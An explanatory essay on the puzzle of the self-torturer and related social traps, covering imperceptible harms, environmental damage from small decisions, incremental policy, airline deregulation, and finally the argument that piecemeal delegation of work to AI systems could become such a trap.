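In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. As *Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes it, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but distant ones feel different, and some are excruciating. Once a week he may compare all the settings before returning to his own and deciding whether to move up by one. According to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), he gets $10,000 for each advance. He can never turn the dial back down.

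Each week he can get $10,000 for a change he cannot feel, so he accepts. After 1,000 weeks, about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark about the self-torturer that "Most of us are like him in one way or another." For example, one more bite of food gives us pleasure and does not make us look fatter, but very many bites do. Steep discounting of the future cannot explain the self-torturer's mistake, if he makes one, because he may care about next year's pain as much as today's.

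Four claims about him look plausible, but they cannot all be true:

- He prefers every setting, with its extra $10,000, to the setting below it.
- He prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million.
- Neither preference is irrational.
- Rational preferences are *transitive*, which means that a person who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A.

He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up the dial. If his preferences were transitive, he would prefer 1,000 to 0, but he prefers 0. Such a man is easy to imagine, so philosophers mostly argue about whether he is irrational and, if so, where he goes wrong.

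### Stopping at a planned point

Quinn's answer was that the man should choose an acceptable setting in advance and stop there. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* points out that this conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, under which it is a mistake to give up something you would prefer to have, all things considered. When the man reaches his planned setting, he would rather be one setting higher, and he still can be. Quinn therefore had to reject part of the standard theory.

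The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that a person should keep to a plan he would now like to change if he can expect to regret changing it but not keeping it. Suppose the man planned to stop at 25. If he goes on to 26, the same reasoning will take him to 27, and he can expect to end up at 1,000.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that a rational man has no reason to expect this. He knows that 1,000 is unacceptable, so he can expect to stop before it. If he stops at 26, he has $10,000 more than he planned and feels no worse, and it is hard to say what he did wrong. They raise the same objection to Duncan Macintosh's proposal that the man pick his stopping point at random from a range he considers safe.

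Their objection is convincing for a man who does stop at 26. It is less convincing for the man who went out every evening while always intending to stop within the week. He can see from his record what happens when he breaks a plan, so Bratman's slide is a realistic forecast for him.

### Whether some steps must make a difference

In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy disputed the assumption that neighbouring settings are equally painful. They imagined the man trying the settings many times in different orders and describing each with a phrase such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". His descriptions of 0 and 1,000 differ completely, so they must start to change somewhere in between. He might call one setting slightly painful 96.3 percent of the time and the next one only 96 percent. That would be evidence that the second setting hurts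 a little more, and if he cares about pain, he should weigh the difference against the money.

Suppose the first advance causes him $30 worth of pain, the second $60, and so on, up to $30,000 for the last.

| Advances so far | Total pay | Total cost of the pain | Cost of the latest advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | $3,330,000 | $1,668,330 | $9,990 |
| 666 | $6,660,000 | $6,663,330 | $19,980 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $15,015,000 | $30,000 |

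He should accept the first 333 offers and refuse the next, because it would cause him $10,020 worth of pain. If he continues, he remains better off than when he started until he accepts the 666th offer. If he accepts every offer, he makes 667 bad choices in a row without ever noticing the pain get worse.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now. If he would describe a setting differently on another occasion, that does not show he feels any difference today.

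They also point out that the answer does not work when each step carries a fixed risk. Suppose every cigarette has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a cancer. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years smokes 292,000 cigarettes and has about a 25 percent chance of cancer. If each cigarette gives the same pleasure, every choice is the same, so under the standard theory he may smoke either every cigarette or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a person who smokes a few and then quits is also rational. But the all-or-none result depends on equal pleasure, so someone who enjoys a cigarette much more at a party than at his desk could smoke only at parties without breaking any rule of the standard theory.

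Their strongest example is Barry, who has chronic back pain. Scientists offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't detect, and nobody will ever repeat the offer. Surely he may accept, even if his pain is already as bad as that of a self-torturer who ought to have stopped. On Arntzenius and McCarthy's account, he would have to refuse if his pain were past the point where another step is worth the money.

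With the invented costs, Barry should accept, since no step costs more than $30,000. At Quinn's price of $10,000, a man at setting 500 should refuse even one offer, because the next step would cost him $15,030. Refusing seems odd if extra pain he cannot feel counts for nothing, but less odd if his pain would be slightly worse for the rest of his life.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also doubt that the first step worth refusing must come before the point where the man would return all the money. In the table it must, because a running total cannot fall below zero while every amount added to it is positive. The disagreement is therefore about whether the value of being at a setting is the sum of the values of the steps that led there.

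### Projects with no exact finishing line

Tenenbaum and Raffman think single steps are the wrong thing to assess. Many of our aims are what they call *vague projects*, which have no definite point of completion. Someone writing a book decides one Sunday to stop reading the newspaper and get back to work. He could have read one more article and still finished the book. The same is true of every article on every other Sunday, but if he always reads one more, he never finishes.

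Someone writing a book never reaches an hour in which he must write or lose the book. By contrast, someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and has passed six of the seven shops that sell it has to stop at the seventh. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the writer must work often enough to finish the book, and that at any particular moment he may work even if he would rather do something else. A pattern of acts can therefore be irrational even though no single act in it is.

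The self-torturer has two such projects: living a life fairly free of pain and making enough money. He is rational if he stops at a point that satisfies both. Barry receives only one offer, which does not threaten his project of avoiding pain, so he should take the money. Their account also explains why the self-torturer seems more foolish than a man who forgets each step and believes every offer is the last. The forgetful man cannot see the series, so it seems wrong to blame him.

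*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post, challenges the whole category of vague projects. It argues that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, and that it would be strange for a writer to aim at some vague level of "good enough". If he simply wants a better book, each extra hour of work has some value, which he can weigh against reading the newspaper in the ordinary way. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution doesn't extend to most vague projects and fails even for the self-torturer. The sorites is the old puzzle of the heap, in which adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, though adding enough grains does. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both this solution and the appeal to plans incomplete.

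The account gives the man little help when he has to decide. By its standard he has gone wrong if he reaches 1,000, but no one can tell him at any setting that he must refuse the next offer. Arntzenius and McCarthy's account does imply that accepting some particular offers is a mistake, though he may find it hard to tell which ones.

### Environmental damage without selfishness

Hardin's herders ruin their pasture because each gains at the others' expense. In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argued that people can damage their surroundings even when no one's interests conflict. When each act has a negligible effect, a single person, or a group that acts as one, may follow understandable but intransitive preferences to ruin. For example, a man who owns a whole valley might clear one more acre every year, never notice the difference,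 and end up with a valley he would have paid to avoid.

University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) connects her argument with an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. He imagines driving a gas-guzzling car just for fun. The drive gives him some pleasure and normally does no meaningful harm through the atmosphere, and he argues that global warming is not his fault. He has the same reason to take the next drive, just as the self-torturer has the same reason to accept each new offer.

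If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, the owner of the valley has made a long series of small mistakes, and his preferences were not reasonable after all. Andreou's practical warning holds either way. Neither getting rid of selfishness nor putting one owner in charge would be enough to protect the valley.

### Tiny effects on many people

Derek Parfit asked whether an act can be wrong if nobody it affects could notice the difference. Edmonds, writing in the New Statesman, introduces the problem with a man who walks across a lawn at night despite a sign forbidding it. His footsteps do no visible harm, but if everyone ignored the sign, the garden would be ruined.

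Parfit's own example, in *Reasons and persons* (1984), involves torturers. In a simple version, 1,000 torturers each torture one victim. They then switch to each pressing a button that raises the pain of all 1,000 victims by a thousandth of the full amount. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim feel noticeably worse. If a thousandth of the pain counts as a thousandth of the harm, each torturer still does as much harm as before, spread over 1,000 people.

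Edmonds calls this problem the "Harmless Torturer". As Shrader-Frechette (1987) explains, Parfit thought that people who excuse such acts because their effects are imperceptible make a "mistake in moral mathematics". She replied that his own account was less simple than he claimed, and that assessing the risk each act adds would be better.

Parfit also held that, in cases of imperceptible benefits, a person should join the group whose members together do the most good, even if he could make more difference alone. *The paradox of group beneficence* (1991) argues against this view, claiming it implies either that an outcome can be less beneficial than itself or that "less beneficial than" is not transitive. The self-torturer's preferences are also not transitive.

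### The chance that one ticket decides

The philosopher Kagan (2011) argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* that most acts of this kind are better described as carrying a small chance of doing a lot of harm. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who does not know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 more chickens. On average, each purchase causes one chicken's worth of suffering. The size of the crate doesn't change this average, since with crates of 100 the chance falls to 1 in 100 and the number of chickens rises to 100.

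The same reasoning applies to trains. Suppose 1,000 travellers would each lose $50 if a service closed, and each of 3,500 tickets has an equal chance of being the one that determines whether it closes. The total loss would be $50,000, so each ticket is worth $50,000 / 3,500, or about $14.29, to the group. The buyer's share is $50 / 3,500, or about 1.4 cents.

If driving on a fine morning is worth $3 more to a traveller than taking the train, he should drive if he cares only about himself. But his drive costs the other travellers $14.29 on average, so he should take the train if he counts each dollar they lose as at least 21 cents of his own.

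Deciding on the whole year at once would not change the selfish traveller's choice. If he takes the train on 50 fine mornings, he gives up $150 and improves his own prospects by 71 cents, while the travellers as a group gain about $714. The man in the earlier example, by contrast, would have refused a month of nights out if he had to choose them all together.

The result depends heavily on the chance that a single ticket is decisive. Kagan notes that the total number sold determines whether it is. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates, as he would have if any one customer had stayed at home. A customer who knew that the total would be 67 could buy a chicken without affecting any chickens' lives. Kagan argues that a customer who has no idea of the total should treat all the possibilities as equally likely.

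A traveller may know more than that. The invented line with 1,000 residents fell $38,750 short of its costs, equivalent to more than 2,200 tickets. Nobody who had seen the accounts would think his own ticket had a 1 in 3,500 chance of saving it. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the appeal to expected effects that Kagan and others make. A traveller who counts the effects on everyone is justified in driving for a $3 advantage only if the chance is less than about 1 in 16,700. The argument therefore still holds if the chance is somewhat lower than 1 in 3,500, but it fails if the line is certain to close.

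Kagan also denied that unfelt increases in pain can add up to agony. If you ask the victim at each setting whether he is in pain, he answers "no" at 0 and "yes" at 1,000, so at some point his answer must change, if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one. The change may be hard to notice, because settings 66 and 67 might seem identical when he compares them directly, even though only 67 feels different from 0. Kagan concluded that in every such series some acts make a difference.

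The philosopher Julia Nefsky has questioned this argument, especially for outcomes with blurred boundaries. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks she found serious shortcomings in it but did not show that Kagan's conclusion was wrong. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* argues that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter about whether one contribution plays any part in the harm. A railway closure is an easier case because the company either runs a train or does not.

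### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defends the common belief that a person should do his part because it could help. She argues that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it, though some contributions are superfluous and don't help. In another of Parfit's examples, people pour pints of water into a cart for a crowd of thirsty men, and each pint gives each man no more than an extra drop. On Nefsky's view, a pint can help as long as the men might still go thirsty because too few people give water. Likewise, a train ticket could help save a line as long as the line might still close for lack of passengers.

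Nefsky's proposal fits how people often think about voting or picking up litter, and it does not require anyone to guess at a chance of 1 in 3,500. But the traveller gives up $3 each time, and it is hard to know how much help is worth $3 if the result would be the same without it. Fanciullo examines the proposal in *What Is the Point of Helping?*

Nefsky also imagined torturers who each receive a clear benefit for adding an imperceptible amount of pain. *When is inefficacy objectionable?* (2020), another blog post, replies that if the benefit outweighs the extra pain, repeating the exchange is also worthwhile, and if it does not, each act is already wrong. This is a good answer where harms add up, as they do in the self-torturer's table. It doesn't cover a railway that closes if it sells fewer than a fixed number of tickets, because the harm one person does by driving depends on how many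 others drive.

### Three meanings of "reasonable"

A choice can be reasonable in the sense that it benefits the chooser more than it harms him. Driving on a fine morning is reasonable in this sense, and so is adding a bull to a shared pasture. The next cigarette is not, for a smoker who keeps trying to quit, because he bears the harm himself. Another advance is not reasonable for the self-torturer after 333 advances either, unless Quinn was right that each advance is better for him however far he has gone.

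A choice can also be reasonable given what the chooser knows. The farmers who first sprayed DDT could not have known about the harm, and the players on the money machine who received no hint knew little about how their choices affected later rewards. Kahn made a similar claim when he wrote that a traveller had no rational basis for believing that one drive endangered the railway. The traveller could not have seen any effect, but he could have known that fares kept the trains running. A small chance of a large loss can be worth considering even if nobody ever learns which ticket made the difference.

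A choice is reasonable all things considered if it is still the best one after counting everybody's gains and losses. When each ticket has a 1 in 3,500 chance of being decisive, driving is not reasonable in this sense, because its expected cost to the travellers is nearly five times what the driver gains. But suppose every traveller cares about the others as much as himself, and knows that the rest will drive and that the line is 2,200 tickets short. Taking the train alone would cost him $3 without saving the line, so he is right to drive. All 1,000 travellers can reason correctly in this way and lose a train they would all have been better off keeping.

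## Larger decisions and other ways out

Someone could save the train by making one decision about the whole line or by changing what each trip costs the traveller, but better reasoning by each traveller will not save it.

### Marshes and the Everglades

In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist Odum (1982) wanted more decisions about the whole. He wrote that the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their marshland between 1950 and 1970. People converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses one at a time, without anyone planning the overall loss. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked. He gave no source for the figure. He also gave no evidence of what the public wanted, so his claim about what they would have chosen is a guess, like Kahn's about the pledges.

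Nobody stopped the loss of marsh because each project took so little. Suppose a coast has 1,000 hectares of marsh and each developer fills two. Each project takes 0.2 percent of the marsh, and an official who judges it on its own can truthfully report that it makes hardly any difference. After 250 projects, half the marsh is gone. The officials made no mistake about any single project, but none of them had the job of asking how much marsh the coast should keep.

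In 1969, Connecticut began to require a state permit for filling or dredging a tidal marsh. Losses then fell sharply. Officials still dealt with one application at a time, but they worked under a rule meant to protect all the marshes.

Odum's other main example is the Florida Everglades, which he thought had suffered from "a multitude of small pin pricks". People added one more drainage canal, road or retirement village, or one more well to supply Miami. Together these reduced the flow of water into the national park, made droughts worse and led to unnaturally hot fires. The example is weaker than that of the marshes, because much of the damage came from a large decision. In 1948 Congress approved a single federal project of canals, levees and pumps across southern Florida, which the Army Corps of Engineers then built.

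In Odum's ideal system, experts at the top set rules, and local governments and individuals make their own choices within them. He wanted stronger federal environmental agencies, at least a few scientists who study whole ecosystems, and planners who consider the combined effect of all their small decisions. He doubted that any of this would happen. The agencies were slowed by their own procedures and left decisions to lower levels by default. Politicians found it easier to decide about one tract of land than to plan for a region, and President Reagan was moving power away from the federal government. Scientists won grants and tenure by solving small problems.

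A wider view would not have been enough in some of his own cases. Fishermen kept catching green turtles although people already knew the species was threatened. A fisherman is in the same position as one of Hardin's herders, because a turtle he spares may just be caught by the next boat.

### Platt's ways out

Platt thought that societies had long known how to escape many traps, and that much of the despair of his time came from ignoring those methods. He listed six ways out, though he introduced them as five.

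Platt's first way out was to shorten the delay before a consequence is felt. Some people trying to give up smoking wrapped each cigarette in foul-smelling tape, which spoiled the first puff. The same method can get people over a social fence. The highways of Indiana and Ohio were jammed, and new ones would bring benefits only years later. The states set up toll-road corporations, which sold bonds and used the money to pay builders straight away. Investors and workers got an early reward for producing a later benefit, and drivers were glad to pay the toll. An annual railway pass works similarly, since the traveller pays in June for the train he will want in January. Platt also counted warning labels on cigarette packets, but a label only describes a distant harm and does not make it arrive sooner.

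He also suggested adding a new reward or punishment to the act itself. He thought traffic fines work fairly well because the police catch many offenders, who pay soon afterwards. He thought that most punitive laws deterred people much less, and that incentives in contracts and administrative law did more. For situations like the mattress on the Cape Cod road, he proposed medals for civilians.

Sometimes an invention removes the later harm, so people don't have to change their behavior. Penicillin did this for syphilis. A cure for lung cancer would do much the same for smokers, although counting on one is a gamble.

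Another method is to reward a competing activity. A student who plays cards every night can give himself a mark for every six hours of study and an afternoon in the woods for every ten marks. The afternoon takes 60 hours of study to earn, so the marks matter because they reward him in the meantime.

People caught in a loop may need an outsider to change it. Platt described work by the psychologists Tharp and Wetzel with delinquent children, whose misbehaviour brought them attention from scoldings, excitement from the police and admiration from their friends. Tharp and Wetzel found a teacher or other adult who saw the child every day and could reward better behaviour with marks, which the child exchanged for television or horse riding. Within a few weeks the child's behaviour began to change, parents, teachers and police began to treat him differently, and the outsiders could withdraw. Platt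 reported considerable success but gave no figures.

The last method is to place an authority above everyone involved. Fish and game commissions sell licences, limit catches and close the season, often with the support of the hunters and fishermen. Not every authority has enough power. Platt noted that the international whaling committee could not restrain the Russian and Japanese fleets.

He may have announced five ways because the last two overlap. A bank that collects a family's Christmas savings every month is an outsider the family can dismiss, while a game commission can fine people who ignore it. But he classed social security deductions with the bank, even though people can't refuse them.

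Platt suspected that an authority is easier to set up among many competitors than among two or three, because the others can more easily resist one strong member who pleads for special treatment. But a large group is harder to bring together, and each member has less reason to do the work. The thousand residents on the imaginary railway line would all benefit from an annual pass, but each would gain little from the work of organising it.

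### Charging for the next step

In their 1980 book, Cross and Guyer grouped the ways out of social traps into four kinds: changing the rewards, compensating the victims, imposing rules and teaching people to recognise traps. They thought changing the rewards was the most promising. A person who experiences the real costs and benefits of an act soon after doing it faces an ordinary *trade-off* and can choose for himself. Teaching may not be enough. In *Social traps and environmental policy*, Costanza wrote that scientific understanding and public awareness of environmental problems had increased tremendously, yet people were managing the problems less well in too many cases.

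Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, worked out how a charge could stop the auction for a dollar, in which the second-highest bidder has to pay too. Suppose one man has bid a dollar and his rival has bid 95 cents. If the rival drops out, he loses 95 cents. If he bids $1.05 and wins, he loses only 5 cents. If he bids $1.05 and the other man bids again, he is 10 cents worse off than if he had stopped. He should therefore raise if he thinks his chance of winning, *p*, satisfies

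*p* > (new bid − old bid) / prize = (1.05 − 0.95) / 1.00 = 0.10

A 10 percent chance seems plausible to the bidder, so he raises, and his opponent then reasons the same way. In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike found that most people, including experienced managers, escalated and lost money in a simplified version of the auction.

Now suppose the auctioneer multiplies the cost of the new bid by 1.86. The $1.05 bid then costs $1.95, so the rival would lose 95 cents even if he won the dollar, the same amount he would lose by stopping. Another bid is therefore not worth making, however likely he is to win. Costanza wrote that a tax of this kind stopped the bidding at any level when he tried it in class, but he reported no figures or comparison with untaxed auctions.

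His formula can stop a bidder who has already gone a long way because it taxes the new bid and not the old one. If the auctioneer taxed every bid at the same rate from the start, the rival would owe $1.77 for dropping out and $1.95 for going on. The difference is only about 19 cents, so a 19 percent chance of winning would be enough to keep him bidding. The two men would in effect be playing the original game for a prize of 54 cents.

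A charge on each trip could also settle whether Kahn's travellers should keep their train. In the earlier example with a hundred travellers, each valued driving on a fine morning at $3, and losing the train cost each of them $200 a year. Spread over 50 fine mornings, that loss comes to $4 a drive. If the town charged $4 for each fine-weather drive, everyone would take the train. If driving were worth $5, they would pay the charge and drive, and the line would close. As long as the town gave the money back, they would be better off, because each would gain $250 a year from driving and lose $200 from the closure. The town would not have to decide whether to keep the railway, but it would have to know that losing it costs each traveller $200 a year, which is the kind of sum Kahn's pledge test was meant to find.

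Costanza proposed a world tax on new weapons, large enough to make up the difference between what they cost to build and the damage they could do. In the classroom, an auctioneer could collect the tax, but no similar authority stands above the nuclear powers. He suggested that countries without nuclear weapons might impose it together by threatening to stop trading with those that had them. He also recognised that a peace movement in only one country makes it politically harder for that country's government to build weapons, which might lead it to value victory even more. Pressure on one country may therefore leave both still competing.

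When costs are delayed, it is harder to get people to accept a charge at all, even by a binding vote like those that saved the shared pools. In one laboratory market, participants bought goods whose use imposed costs, then voted on whether to tax the goods. Most voted for the tax when the costs came at once, but significantly fewer did when the costs came later.

### Laws against judging a project in slices

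A developer can also split a large decision into small ones on purpose. If the law requires an environmental study for any peat works of 50 hectares or more, a company that wants to strip 200 hectares of bog can apply for five sites of 40 hectares each to stay below the threshold.

A European directive of 1985 required governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving them. For some kinds of project, including peat extraction and the planting of forests, each country could set its own thresholds. Ireland set them by area alone, and for peat the threshold was 50 hectares. The European Commission sued, and in 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland (case C-392/96). The Court held that Ireland should have considered a project's nature and location as well as its size, because a small project can ruin a rare site. It also held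 that Ireland had failed to stop developers from avoiding the law by splitting projects into smaller ones.

The ruling also covers separate projects by different people. If a country ignores their cumulative effect, the Court reasoned, every project of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they do serious damage. Ireland had not required an assessment of a single peat project, although machines had made small-scale extraction much more intensive and valuable bogs were steadily disappearing. Odum described the same pattern in marshes. But the Court did not tell Ireland to save its bogs, and a government that has assessed the damage may still allow it.

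In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, also requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, but not to choose the least harmful option. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued rules telling agencies to consider an action's effects together with those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out. The council recognised in the rules that individually minor actions can have significant effects together, and Odum made the same point four years later.

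The Council dropped that requirement in 2020, restored it in 2022, and withdrew all its rules under the Act in 2025. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed what the Act itself requires, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Several Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which succeeded the commission that had ruled on Ithaca's trains, approved it after a study that ran to more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the study inadequate, partly because it had not fully examined the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage.

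The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones, and that judges should give agencies wide latitude in deciding how far a study goes. An agency must still consider the later or distant effects of its own project, such as pollution that a river carries downstream. So an agency that approves the filling of one marsh must examine the damage from that filling, but it now has much more freedom to leave out what later developers will do. Agencies follow their own procedures, many of which they rewrote in 2025. Some states, including California, have laws that require a study of cumulative effects.

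The evidence that such studies work is thin. Cooper and Sheate reviewed 50 British environmental statements in 2002 and found that about half mentioned cumulative effects and fewer than one in five discussed them. Developers often neglected the question, but these figures don't show whether the land fared any better when they addressed it. An agency can also describe the combined damage thoroughly and still approve the next project, since one more project adds very little. A limit on the total loss avoids this. If a state decides to keep 900 of its 1,000 hectares of marsh, officials can approve fifty two-hectare projects one at a time, but they must refuse the next one.

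### The case for small steps

To set the limit at 900 hectares, the state has to know something about what marshes are worth and what people will need in 30 years. The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that governments could answer such questions well. His 1959 essay "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" compared two ways of making policy. In the first, an official ranks all the relevant values, lists every possible policy, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. Lindblom argued that nobody can do this for a complicated problem, because people disagree about values and no one has the time or information. In the second, which is what officials do in practice, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, look at what happens and adjust. Lindblom thought this method was sensible and that officials had no reason to be ashamed of it.

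He defends small policy changes because officials can learn from them. Officials can use experience of similar changes to predict the result, and each step tests the forecast behind the previous one. They can often correct mistakes fairly quickly. Small changes also make agreement easier, because people who disagree about ultimate aims may still accept the same change.

The 1948 project in Florida shows what Lindblom feared from comprehensive plans. Its designers wanted to control floods and supply water, and they could not foresee all the effects on the wetlands. Once the Army had built the canals, and farms and suburbs had come to depend on them, changing course became very expensive. In 2000 Congress approved another large plan, this time to restore some of the natural flow. Building one section first and waiting to see its effect on the wetland might have revealed the problem earlier,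 but only if the engineers had been looking for it.

Lindblom recognised that an official using his method, who considers only small changes, may miss an excellent policy because no short chain of steps leads to it from the present one. He also accepted that officials leave out important consequences, but expected other agencies and interest groups to speak up for what one official neglected. This safeguard often failed in Odum's examples, as when nobody lobbied for the marsh as the first 50 tracts were lost, because people did not yet miss them.

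### Why Kahn came to want a fast change

Kahn's 1979 lecture describes another problem with small steps. When he took charge of airline regulation, he planned to remove the controls gradually and examine the results at each stage, much as Lindblom recommended. He was cautious by temperament, and Congress and the airlines' investors feared what sudden competition would do to an industry that had just come through five or six years of dismal earnings. He also thought airline managers needed time to prepare after 40 years of protection.

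But partial regulation gave airlines reasons to behave in ways that made sense under neither full regulation nor full competition. As long as some routes stayed closed, a licence to fly one was valuable because it kept others out. Some airlines told the board that they would apply for more licences than they could use profitably, run just enough flights to keep them, and crowd routes with planes to shut out rivals. Kahn concluded that the board had to convince airlines that licences would soon be worthless, by opening the routes.

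Two newcomers wanted to fly commuters from Midway, a nearly unused airport in Chicago, at about half the usual fares. Their applications took almost two years, which gave the established airlines time to announce that they would match the fares. At least one planned to do so before the newcomers could get their licences. Kahn compared the procedure to a patent system in reverse, because it gave the inventor's rivals the head start. Several local bodies asked the board to give one or both newcomers exclusive rights at Midway for a year or two. The board instead opened the six routes in the case to every applicant, and then proposed to open 17 more, so that the established airlines could not cover them all. One newcomer had insisted that it could not start without exclusive rights, but it welcomed the larger number of routes.

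The order of the steps caused trouble too. The board had relaxed its control of fares while newcomers were still waiting for licences, and Kahn worried that the established airlines had used the time to fill the market with discounts. If the board had opened routes first, airlines would have kept competing by adding flights instead of cutting fares, and planes would have been emptier. He decided to press ahead with both fares and routes.

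The general point, which economists call the *theory of the second best*, is that removing one fault from an arrangement may make things worse while others remain. This affects Lindblom's argument because an official who takes one step learns how the halfway state works, which may tell him little about the final one. If the board had opened a few routes and seen airlines flood them with unprofitable flights, it might have concluded that competition was destructive, when the value of the remaining licences had caused the flooding.

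Kahn also complained that opponents of change put the whole burden of proof on its supporters. They demanded guarantees that no town would lose service even temporarily and that no airline would go bankrupt, along with a detailed forecast of the new route system. They did not ask the same of the regulator, which had admitted that it could not make such forecasts. In this way, cautious steps can protect an arrangement that nobody would choose when starting afresh.

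His evidence is limited because he was describing his own policy while it was still under way. He called moving directly to open competition an "act of faith" and said it was not yet clear whether the board had freed fares too early.

His fast change also differed greatly from the Florida canals. The board removed a rule instead of designing a new route map. Airlines could then enter and leave routes as they pleased, so a company that chose a route badly could drop it the next season. The large decision determined who was free to choose, and it left the details to many small choices that people could reverse.

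### Quick feedback and a way back

Small steps are safer when the results of each one appear before the next is taken. Suppose a state approves ten marsh projects a year, and fishermen notice fewer young fish 15 years after the marshes where the fish grow are gone. By the time anyone sees the effect of the first project, officials have approved 150 more. If the effect had appeared within a year, they would have approved ten. The results also have to be clear enough to connect with the act that caused them. Players on the money machine faced the consequences within a minute, and most still did not work out what was happening.

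Faster feedback helps only if the person who sees the result makes the decision or can influence whoever does. A factory's owners may learn within a day that their waste is killing fish downstream and carry on, because the fishermen bear the loss. A quicker report changes nothing unless somebody can fine the factory or make it pay for the damage.

Being able to reverse a decision matters as much as learning its effects. A city that drops an evening bus route for a month soon hears from its passengers, and it can restore the route if it still has the drivers and buses. A trial like this is a better way to decide than a vote beforehand, when people can only guess how much they will miss the bus. If the city has sold the buses and the passengers have bought cars, the complaints come too late. Bogs are a harder case because peat takes thousands of years to form, so a lost bog can't be brought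 back even when the damage is clearly reported.

People can sometimes pay to keep a decision reversible. The Lehigh Valley, which kept its tracks open for freight, could have suspended the passenger service for one winter, stored the coaches, and asked the towns along the line in spring what they would pledge to restore it. Storage would have cost money, but residents would have answered Kahn's question after a winter without the train, while the railway could still bring it back.

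## The claim that piecemeal delegation to AI is such a trap

A railway that stores its coaches for a winter can change its mind in the spring. A firm that hands its work to AI systems one task at a time may lose that chance without anyone deciding to give it up, and several writers think the same could happen to whole societies. The claim has five premises:

- People give work to AI systems through many separate approvals, and nobody decides on the total.
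- Each approval is reasonable on its own terms.
- The costs come later, or fall on people other than those who approve.
- Each step makes it harder to go back.
- The people affected would refuse the total if someone asked them.

If all five are true, piecemeal delegation is a social trap like the one that caught Kahn's travellers. If people can easily take the work back, it is closer to an experiment. If they would accept the combined result of their separate delegations, it is a trade, like taking on a mortgage to buy a house.

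Suppose an insurer employs 40 people to decide claims. It lets an AI system settle claims for broken windscreens, then lost luggage, then storm damage, and so on through 20 kinds of claim. Each change needs approval only from the manager who handles that kind of claim.

### Small approvals and large commitments

The insurer's records would show whether its delegation was piecemeal. If they contain 20 approvals on 20 different dates, with no discussion of how many assessors the company should keep, the delegation was piecemeal. If they contain a board minute ordering the automation of the whole office, it was not, and a bad result would mean that the board had made a bad large decision.

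In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect people to lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They expect AI systems to write emails and do office work at first, and later to run supply chains too large for any person to follow. They support this forecast with reasoning, not measurements. They also think automation may strike entire sectors at once, which fits the pattern of small decisions less well because people would notice it.

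Other decisions about AI, such as building a data centre, are large and deliberate from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the biggest AI projects to the Manhattan Project, and report that investment in training AI systems has doubled every year for nearly a decade. But the company that builds a data centre decides how much computing to sell, while an insurer decides which claims to stop reading. The large decision can still make the small ones more likely. Once the centre is running, one more task costs little compared with the building, so the owner has a reason to set low prices and win as many small approvals as possible.

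Whether a decision is large also depends on the outcome in question. Automating the whole claims office is a large decision for the insurer but a small one for the country's labour market, and no board decides for the labour market as a whole. The premise that delegation happens through small decisions can therefore be false of most firms and still true of the economy.

### Whether each approval makes sense

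An approval is reasonable on its own terms if its benefits to the approver outweigh its drawbacks for him, given what he could have known. The insurer could check this by giving the same 1,000 windscreen claims to its assessors and to the AI system, then comparing the errors and the expense. If managers approved the change without a test like this, and a test would have stopped them, they were careless, and better testing would solve the problem.

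Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even careful managers would approve delegating to AI, because competitors who rely on it will outpace anyone who refuses. Firms therefore replace human managers to avoid an immediate loss, not because they want to give up authority. Armies face the same incentive, as in an arms race, since a force without AI would be outmatched.

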